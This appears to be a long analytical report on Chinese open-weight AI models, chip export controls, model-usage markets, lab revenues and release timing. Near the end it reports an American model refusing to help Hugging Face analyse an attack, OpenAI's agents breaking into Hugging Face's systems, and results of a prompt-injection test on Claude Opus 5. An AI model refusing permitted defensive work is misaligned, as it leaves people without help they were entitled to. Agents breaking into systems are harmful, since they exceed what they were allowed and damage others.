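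A developer that distils Claude is in a sense using Anthropic's chips, since they produced the answers its model learns from. Reuters suggests that distillation could therefore undercut American controls on chip exports. But distillation replaces only part of the computing a developer needs, and Chinese companies have had to find the rest elsewhere.

Many of the American chips that Chinese developers use were legal to buy at the time. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia sold in China until the US government banned its sale there in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow at training but well suited to inference because it has plenty of fast memory. According to Tobin, Nvidia said in July 2025 that the US government had approved H20 sales under licence.

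Other chips reached China illegally. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* cites reports that the Commerce Department deliberately ignored the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

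Renting is harder to classify, because a Chinese company can use banned chips in a Malaysian or Thai data centre without any chip entering China. In a July post quoted in The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*, Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of also using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Buying the servers would have broken the export rules, but renting the chips in Thailand may not have. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. But the department says a licence was already required if the Chinese customer used more than half of a data centre's capacity.

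Chinese chips are a growing alternative to American ones. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's technology, according to GMA News, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is another large model built around Chinese chips. Adapting a finished model to run on a chip is easier than training it there, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one faulty connection can hold them all up. A model that runs on Huawei chips was therefore not necessarily trained on them. The Chinese state pays for much of the work on domestic chips. Tobin reports that it has put nearly $100 billion into a semiconductor fund since 2014 and finances data centres that private companies would pay for in the United States.

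### Have the export controls worked?

Critics argue that the controls failed, or even helped China by forcing its engineers to become efficient. There is some direct evidence for the second claim, since DeepSeek had to design V3's training around the H800's slow connections. Taboga lists engineering ingenuity under the controls among the reasons commentators gave for R1's low cost. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) likewise presents the controls as part of why China took a different path. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy chips from Huawei that they might otherwise have ignored.

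Having to save computing power is still a disadvantage, because DeepSeek's methods would have produced a better model on more chips, and American labs could copy those methods as soon as DeepSeek published them. Export controls could not have prevented V3, because DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 chips, which is few enough to buy before a ban or smuggle after it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the other reading in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought DeepSeek had a mixture of chips that Washington had not yet banned, chips shipped before a ban and some that were probably smuggled. Without the controls, he argued, DeepSeek would have had a full fleet of H100s. He expected AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips, which would be much harder to smuggle than thousands. On this view, the controls take effect with a delay,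 because companies can first use the chips they already have and exploit gaps in the rules. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because his company competes with the Chinese developers, but others can check his argument.

Chinese developers have said much the same about shortages. Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to researching its next models. These statements are more convincing than Amodei's, since admitting a shortage does not help a company win customers.

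Moonshot could train K3 but not serve everyone who wanted it, so it paused subscriptions in July. This shows that the chip shortage limits serving more than training. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an analyst who says that running K3 well takes a rack of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips, which costs $4 million to $6 million. Moonshot is not allowed to buy these racks. Foreign hosts have them and can run the published weights, but they keep much of the revenue. The shortage also affects training more than it used to, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice tasks, which takes chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

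K3 counts against the stronger versions of both arguments. If controls alone decided the race, a Chinese company should not have come within about five months of the frontier almost four years after the controls began. But Washington did not enforce them consistently. The Korea Times reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed a promised new rule. If Kratsios is right about the GB300s, Moonshot needed chips that the controls were supposed to keep from it, which would be both a failure of enforcement and a sign that the chips matter.

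### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The bureau's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

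Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies based in Macau and in other countries under American arms restrictions, such as Russia and Iran. Operators who already have the chips also need authorisation to start renting that much computing power to such a company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the requirement also covers rented chips that someone else uses to train a model for such a company.

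The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 is rated at 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750. VOA puts the limit at about 330 chips because it counts a more advanced chip, rated at around 36,000.

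A limit of a few hundred chips is low for a frontier developer. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take about five months on 750 chips of that class. K3 activates nearly three times as many weights, so pre-training it on the same amount of text, at the same speed, would take almost 14 months. A Chinese company could still repeat R1 under the limit but could hardly train K3's successor. Linked data centres count as one under the limit. Smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres would apparently remain legal, but they would be more useful for serving customers than for training one large model.

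The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any purpose, because the bureau sees a high risk that they will end up in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. The limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies to them. The one notable exception to that limit is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, but the same chips can run both kinds, so the bureau will depend on data centres to report honestly.

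The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets the department regulate access to computing power as a service, because the department had supported a bill to give it that authority. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced and that would have allowed unlicensed single orders of more than twice the new limit.

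The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and of breaking understandings between the two countries, and promised "necessary measures". President Trump, who was on his way to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week, told reporters that he understood both the officials who wanted a friendlier approach to China and those willing to risk a confrontation. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

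## Have open-weight models taken business from the frontier labs?

Chinese open-weight models have taken a large share of use among developers who shop around for models, and some companies have dropped American models for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales have still grown very fast, though competition from open models has helped push down the labs' prices and may have slowed their growth.

### Who uses the Chinese models?

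The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Taboga estimated how many tokens OpenRouter handled in three separate weeks and how many of them went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US labs' closed models | Their share | All other models |
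|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four labs' volume grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months, but their share fell from 64 to 23 percent. Almost all of that fall came in the last six months, from January to July 2026, when their volume nearly tripled while everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. R1 therefore reduced their share very little in its first year.

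Chinese models have kept their lead since. By 22 November they had been ahead on OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The run therefore began about a week after DeepSeek released V4. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December, Chinese developers had 73 percent of tokens and American developers had 19 percent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which summarises a CNBC report.

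The size of the Chinese lead depends on the unit of measurement. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) counts requests instead of tokens. For a week in early October, it reports that Chinese models received 48 percent of requests, compared with 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. Measuring spending would probably put the American developers ahead. If a Chinese token cost a tenth as much as an American one, a split of 73 to 19 in tokens would give the American developers more than 70 percent of what customers spent on the two groups. Some tokens bring in no money. In one October week, a free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash was the third most used model, with 13.7 trillion of the 188 trillion tokens reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*.

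A more serious problem is that OpenRouter's customers are unusual. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market. Frank Nagle says it attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because the point of the service is "to be able to swap between models" (quoted in Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the customers as mostly app developers, including many young companies and start-ups. The data company YipitData found that OpenRouter's customers moved to cheap models far more quickly than other groups of customers.

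OpenRouter also misses companies that run open models on their own machines, which makes open models look less popular than they are. But it misses large companies that buy directly from the labs and everyone who pays for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, too, so its request shares are a poor guide to revenue. In October, Anthropic had only about 4 percent of requests, while OpenAI had 18.6 percent. Yet Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, while OpenAI's was running near $50 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

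OpenRouter's data is a better guide to changes among the same sort of customer, even if most American companies do not resemble its users. American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in early 2025, according to CNBC figures in *U.S. Tech Companies Turn to Chinese AI Models as Domestic Costs Skyrocket*. From 8 February 2026 the share was above 30 percent every week and peaked at 46 percent, as Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* also reports.

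Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, over the year to July 2026, Xinhua reports. The figure excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT, so it shows that Chinese developers lead among open models but not whether closed models have lost business. Downloads also don't measure the number of users. Xinhua cites a total of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, which exceeds the world's population. One company may download the same files every time it starts a new server, a student may try a small model once and delete it, and a host may download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

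Companies that talk about their choices give a clearer picture of what they use the models for:

- Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 agent ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Gordon reports.
- DoorDash, the delivery company, sends what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi.
- Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, according to Fortune (2026).
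- Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to another report in Fortune (2026).
- Lindy, a start-up with about 25 employees, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June.

The AI startup Lindy switched entirely from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model hosted by an American company in the United States, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. The money Anthropic lost therefore went to the American host rather than to DeepSeek. Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company had been paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff, and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". The Decoder also reports that Crivello would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices.

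Such examples cannot show how common switching is, because the press has little reason to report that a company is staying with Claude, and companies that leave may not say so, especially now that members of Congress are questioning American users of Chinese models. The amounts are also small compared with the labs' sales. If a thousand customers who each spent $5 million a year left Anthropic, it would lose $5 billion a year, about 6 percent of the annualized sales it reported for October.

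### When does cheaper AI raise total spending?

The arithmetic is the same as for chip demand after R1: if the price falls by 90 percent, customers spend more in total only if their use grows more than tenfold. Economists describe the response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If *e* is constant,

new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − *e*).

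A price cut raises total spending if *e*, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1, as the Jevons paradox requires, and lowers it if *e* is below 1. A 90 percent cut raises use 12.6-fold and spending by 26 percent if *e* is 1.1, but if *e* is 0.8, use grows 6.3-fold and spending falls by 37 percent.

Demirer and colleagues estimated *e* from open models that several companies host at different prices. Because the hosts offer the same model, differences in use are more likely to reflect price than model quality. They found that a host whose price was 1 percent lower handled about 1.1 percent more tokens. However, some of those tokens came from rival hosts, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and they conclude that a price cut is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They don't rule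 out a larger effect over several years, since companies need time to find uses for AI and build them into their products.

OpenRouter's figures for 2026 allow a rough comparison of use and price. UA.News reports that the number of paid tokens grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, while the average price fell by 83 percent. Spending rose 7.6-fold because use grew far more than the about sixfold increase needed to offset the lower price.

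As with the growth in the year after R1, lower prices did not necessarily cause the increase. With *e* at 1.1, an 83 percent price cut would raise use only about sevenfold and spending by about a fifth. The remaining sixfold growth in use would need another cause, such as better models, AI agents that work through long jobs, or new customers joining OpenRouter. The average price also fell partly because customers chose cheaper models, rather than because the model they already used was cut in price.

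The figures do not separate open from closed models, so they do not show how much of the extra money went to the labs. In Taboga's table, the four labs' volume on OpenRouter grew almost 39-fold, so their revenue there would have shrunk only if their average price had fallen by more than 97 percent. Their list prices fell by far less than that between January 2025 and July 2026, so they almost certainly earned more than before, even on the marketplace where they lost the most share.

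### What the labs earn

Anthropic told investors on 14 October that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion and that it had made a profit on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). PYMNTS reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent and quarterly revenue more than three times that of all of 2025. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, which implies less than $17 billion, so OpenAI's sales were now running at about three times their level of the year before.

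By 31 October, Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year, had reached about $81 billion, according to a filing with the US securities regulator cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Earlier in October, investors had cut their forecasts for the end of the year to about $74 billion because quarterly growth had slowed to 45 percent. The company passed the lower forecast two months early. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) notes that the company also warned in the filing that growth might slow sharply.

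The developers of the open models earn far less than the frontier labs. Moonshot's recurring revenue was about $300 million a year in June, according to Taboga, less than half a percent of Anthropic's October rate. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint told CNBC that open models may bring customers to a company's cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from them is uncertain.

The labs' revenue has risen, but it might have grown even faster without Chinese competition. Prices offer some evidence that it would have. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent, and that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. It presents both moves as attempts to keep customers from switching to Chinese models. OpenAI now needs five times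 as much use of Luna to earn as much from it as before the cut. Competition between the American labs and cheaper computing would also have lowered prices, so Chinese models account for only part of these cuts.

### Why did buyers pay more in 2025?

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, before most of the shift. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and brought in about 96 percent of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models on average over the period, and eight times as much in the summer, when the average prices were $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's.

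Many buyers could apparently have used a better model for less money. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, customers used open ones 63 to 88 percent less than closed ones. The study estimates that customers across the market could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching to an open model wherever one was cheaper and scored higher on the tests.

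Nagle acknowledges that this leaves out the cost of switching, so the achievable savings were probably much less than $25 billion. The study also cannot establish why customers paid more. Taboga's explanation is that the weights are only one part of the service they buy. A programmer who pays for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also gets software that finds the relevant files, runs the tests and handles failures. Publishing a model's weights does not give customers this software or the other parts of the service, such as search indexes that supply current information, data centres that allow fast responses, and contracts that promise security and support.

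Switching costs can keep customers even if a rival offers all that. A company may have given an agent access to its code, written hundreds of prompts for one model and built its own tests around the way that model behaves. If it switches, it has to redo some of this work. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that on Microsoft's Azure cloud, most companies using several models still sent more than 90 percent of their use to one. On OpenRouter, Claude 3.7 took over almost exactly the use that Claude 3.5 lost, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini hardly changed.

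Trust matters most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, which need a supplier they can hold liable. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence services, and Taboga mentions a case in 2026 in which an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's CV to someone else. Much of this risk comes from using the developer's own service. An American host can sign a contract, keep the data in the United States and run the same weights, as Lindy's host does. This reduces the frontier labs' advantage in trust among customers who are willing to use Chinese weights.

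These explanations fit the wider market better than they fit OpenRouter. OpenRouter customers can change models by editing a line of code, and they often buy only tokens, without a coding agent or a legal guarantee. Taboga treats the premium on OpenRouter as evidence of switching costs, but the tests are at least as likely to have missed something buyers wanted. Nagle and Yue mainly measured performance with graduate-level science questions, while almost half of OpenRouter's tokens went to programming. Buyers had good reason to pay extra for Claude if open models were worse at long coding jobs than at science questions.

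The events of 2026 support this reading. The labs' share collapsed within six months, as Chinese models became much better at agentic work and customers' bills grew. Habit and distrust probably would not have faded that quickly. An earlier reversal also fits. According to Demirer and colleagues, open models' share of OpenRouter rose to 45 percent in August 2025 and fell back to 25 percent by December, largely because xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programmers. These customers seem to care more about price and usefulness than about whether a model is open or where it comes from.

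### What happened with open-source software?

Software companies faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when free programs such as the Linux operating system became good enough for business. Taboga argues that profits moved to other parts of the industry instead of disappearing. Free web-server software made websites cheaper to build, which created demand for databases and cloud computing. Companies with their own engineers used the free programs directly, while others paid for a finished system with technical support. Red Hat built a business supporting Linux, and Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now sells it on its cloud.

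AI has followed much of this pattern. Total use has grown enormously, hosting companies sell access to models whose weights are free, and the labs increasingly sell agents instead of plain tokens. American companies have also published open-weight models. The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes two growing economies, one in which closed labs earn money from the most valuable office work and another in which open models spread more slowly through everything else.

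A company may not survive when its main product becomes free, even if its industry stays profitable, as happened with Sun Microsystems. Sun sold expensive servers with its own version of the Unix operating system, lost customers to Linux on cheap machines, and became part of Oracle in 2010.

AI also differs from open-source software in two ways that help the labs. First, running another copy of a program costs almost nothing, whereas every AI answer uses computing power, so free weights remove the developer's markup but not the cost of inference. Second, volunteers and companies can keep improving an open-source program together, while an open-weight model goes out of date within months and its users depend on one company to pay for the next.

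The frontier labs' spending plans make them more vulnerable to slower growth than software companies were in the 1990s. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, more than its October run rate, so Anthropic will need much higher sales to cover these costs.

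### Which companies are most exposed?

Independent Chinese developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax have the least protection from competition, as suggested when their shares fell after K3's launch. Among American products, the cheaper closed models face the most direct competition, because customers use them for routine work that open models already do well. OpenAI's 80 percent price cut was on one of these cheaper models.

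Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on selling AI than Google does, since Google also has search, advertising and a cloud business that can host other companies' models. OpenAI has some protection because its huge number of ChatGPT users are unlikely to compare token prices. Anthropic looks more exposed because it sells mainly to businesses and programmers, who are the most likely to study their bills, though its growth shows that this has not yet hurt it much. Companies that build on models, such as Cursor and DoorDash, benefit from cheap weights in any case.

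The clearest sign of eroding profits would be a fall in a lab's revenue per dollar spent on computing. Anthropic took in $1.70 for each dollar in the third quarter, PYMNTS reports. If it cut its average price by 41 percent and its computing costs per token stayed the same, that revenue would fall to $1.00, leaving nothing for salaries or other costs. Selling more tokens at that price would help only by spreading the cost of training over more sales, since each extra answer also needs computing. Falling computing costs would allow deeper price cuts, so the ratio is more informative than prices alone.

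A fall in spending by existing customers would be another early sign. A lab's revenue can rise while its older customers move routine work elsewhere, as long as new ones keep arriving. If customers who joined a year ago were spending less with the lab while their total use of AI grew, they would be replacing its models with something cheaper. Another sign would be labs having to cut the price of each new flagship model sooner after release, because open models would then be shortening the time a lab can make money from its lead. Anthropic will have to publish quarterly accounts now that its shares trade publicly, which should at least make its margins easier to follow.

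## Did the releases change what US labs release, and when?

Chinese competition has pushed American companies to lower some prices and to publish more open-weight models. There is little evidence that it changed the release dates of their main models. No lab has publicly cited a Chinese model as a reason to invoke the competitor clauses in its safety rules.

### Did OpenAI hurry after R1?

On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's record fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised what R1 delivered for its price. In the same post, reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, he wrote, "We will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

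investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025) quotes a WIRED report that o3-mini was coming "ahead of its originally planned schedule". Mercer and colleagues also described it as a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI had previewed the model in December 2024. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and would ship it in "a couple of weeks", which is what happened. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* reported that the company had planned to launch it by the end of January. R1 might have moved the date by a few days, but not by much.

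In his 17 January post, which Windows Central quotes, Altman also thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety, so R1 cannot have cut that testing short. R1 may have influenced OpenAI's decision to offer o3-mini for free. Altman's post said the model would be available in ChatGPT and the API but did not mention free access, and by the end of January DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's chart.

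Altman did not name the releases he wanted to bring forward. On 2 February OpenAI announced Deep Research, a tool that does hours of human research in minutes. Mercer and colleagues, writing that week, mentioned speculation that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but thought it was too early to tell. Altman's post is still the clearest case of an American lab publicly linking faster releases to a Chinese model. It shows that he intended to speed up releases, but not that any particular model came out early.

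### Were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash answers to K3?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after K3's launch, which is far too short a time to train and test such a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Opus 5's training data ran to May 2026. Anthropic had also tested early versions with its own staff and outside users, and had inspected more than a million transcripts from training.

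Outsiders may have seen Opus 5 before K3 launched. On 8 July a developer posted screenshots showing an unannounced Anthropic model, "Claude Honeycomb EAP", in the menu of the coding tool Cursor. It disappeared from the menu within hours. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), a blog post dated the day before K3's launch, argued that this was probably Opus 5 and listed rumours of a July release. Anthropic had confirmed nothing, so the identification is a guess.

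Anthropic was also releasing models so often that the timing needs no special explanation. It launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 in the second week of June and Sonnet 5 on 30 June. Of the 57 days between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, 24 fell in the eight days before the release of Fable 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. A Chinese model launched on a random day in that period would have had a 42 percent chance of being followed by a new Claude model within eight days. Counting OpenAI's and Google's releases would make the chance higher.

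Around the same time, Google announced three models together in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, a launch that would be hard to prepare in a week. Google promoted 3.6 Flash as more economical for companies building agents because it used 17 percent fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index and cost less per token.

Some commentators have speculated that American labs keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga reports this idea and finds the sequence of releases consistent with it, but says that no public evidence confirms it. The sequence is also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that a lab in the last weeks of testing a model moved the launch by a few days to win back attention. Only internal documents, such as a launch plan with a later date, could show which happened.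 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* does not mention K3 or any other Chinese model.

### Prices and visible reasoning

OpenAI's prices did change soon after R1. By early February 2025 the company had cut them twice within days, according to Mercer and colleagues.

Much of the pressure on prices in 2026 predated K3. In *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, Forlini (2026) reports that business customers had complained that Fable 5 used so many tokens that it exhausted their budgets. OpenAI was already advertising economical token use when it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a week before K3. Anthropic (2026) had introduced Sonnet 5 at a promotional price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of August. None of this can have been a response to K3, but it may have been a response to cheaper Chinese models in general, since customers such as Lindy had already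 begun to leave.

OpenAI's 80 percent price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is stronger evidence of a price war than Opus 5's price, because it made an existing product cheaper. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 but the same as Opus 4.8, the model it replaced.

R1 also put pressure on OpenAI to show how its models reason. R1 displayed the steps that led to its answers, which was unusual at the time. *Reasoning in High Gear* explains that OpenAI's o3-mini hid its steps but charged for the tokens they used. Mercer and colleagues reported growing pressure on OpenAI to give users access to these tokens. But competitors can train their own models on displayed reasoning, so labs worried about this kind of distillation have a reason to hide it. In 2026 Taboga found that providers were still withholding or summarising their models' reasoning.

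### American open-weight models

American companies have published several open-weight models since R1. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of reasoning models that can run on modest hardware, including consumer graphics chips. Google's Gemma models run on anything from phones to cloud servers. Nvidia's Nemotron models are for companies that build specialised agents, and Nvidia also publishes the training data and methods for some of these models. Taboga treats all three families as part of the American response to Chinese competition. The dates support this best for gpt-oss, because the Gemma and Nemotron families began before R1.

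In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the model-building technology of the start-up Poolside and hiring more than 100 of its engineers. Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in Poolside. The goal was an open-weight model that could compete with DeepSeek's models and K3. Tao (2026) summarises the report in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, written for the state-run Global Times. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had published an open letter eight days after K3's launch. He argued that the race would depend on whether America built an open ecosystem that reached every sector of its economy.

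Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open weights. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told Tao that the more widely models spread, the more chips Nvidia sells. He called the deal a defensive move that might become less of a priority if the competition eased. He also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not changed course. Tao quotes only Chinese analysts, who have reasons to stress Chinese influence, but Chen's account fits the companies involved.

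Two other American open-weight models are Meta's Muse Spark Open and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Like Alibaba, Meta and Amazon can give away a model to support their other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to theirs.

The best Chinese open models are still ahead of the American ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. K3.1 Pro also led the open-weight models on Agent Arena. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese lead in open models reflects what American companies choose to publish more than what they can build, since their best closed models are stronger than any open one.

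### Why a close rival might shorten testing

A lab can charge the most for a new model while nobody else sells one as good, and each extra month of testing shortens that period by a month. An extra month takes up an eighth of the period if a Chinese competitor catches up eight months after the planned release, and a fifth if it catches up after five. A lab that has already fallen behind has even more reason to hurry, because its customers can leave while it tests.

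An American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a week before Moonshot's K3, and Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3. These companies would be under pressure to move quickly even without Moonshot. Chinese models add to that pressure, but it is hard to tell by how much.

The system card for Opus 5 mentions two gaps in testing that could be signs of haste:

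- Earlier cards had included results from a live contest in which outsiders attacked the new model. Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it released the model.
- Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to review a draft of the card's alignment section. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and Anthropic left that analysis for the future.

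Both gaps could have other explanations. Anthropic says it may skip some of its most laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier, and it judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. It had also tested Opus 5 against similar attacks in other ways. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material the model was reading. They succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8.

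Chinese models may be having more effect on what American models refuse to do than on how long labs test them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, an American model refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. The company used an open model from Z.ai instead, Forlini reports. Some users had also complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5. It did not attribute this to competition, and it had found Opus 5 much worse than Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into attacks. But if customers can switch to an open model that refuses less, closed labs have a commercial reason to loosen their filters.

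### What the labs' safety rules allow

The leading labs publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they will take. In April 2025, less than three months after R1, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to do the following:

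- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company announced a rewrite in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

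Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Neither statement singles out China. Anthropic also faced political pressure. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that the change coincided with a meeting with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who reportedly told Anthropic to relax its safeguards for military use or risk losing a $200 million contract.

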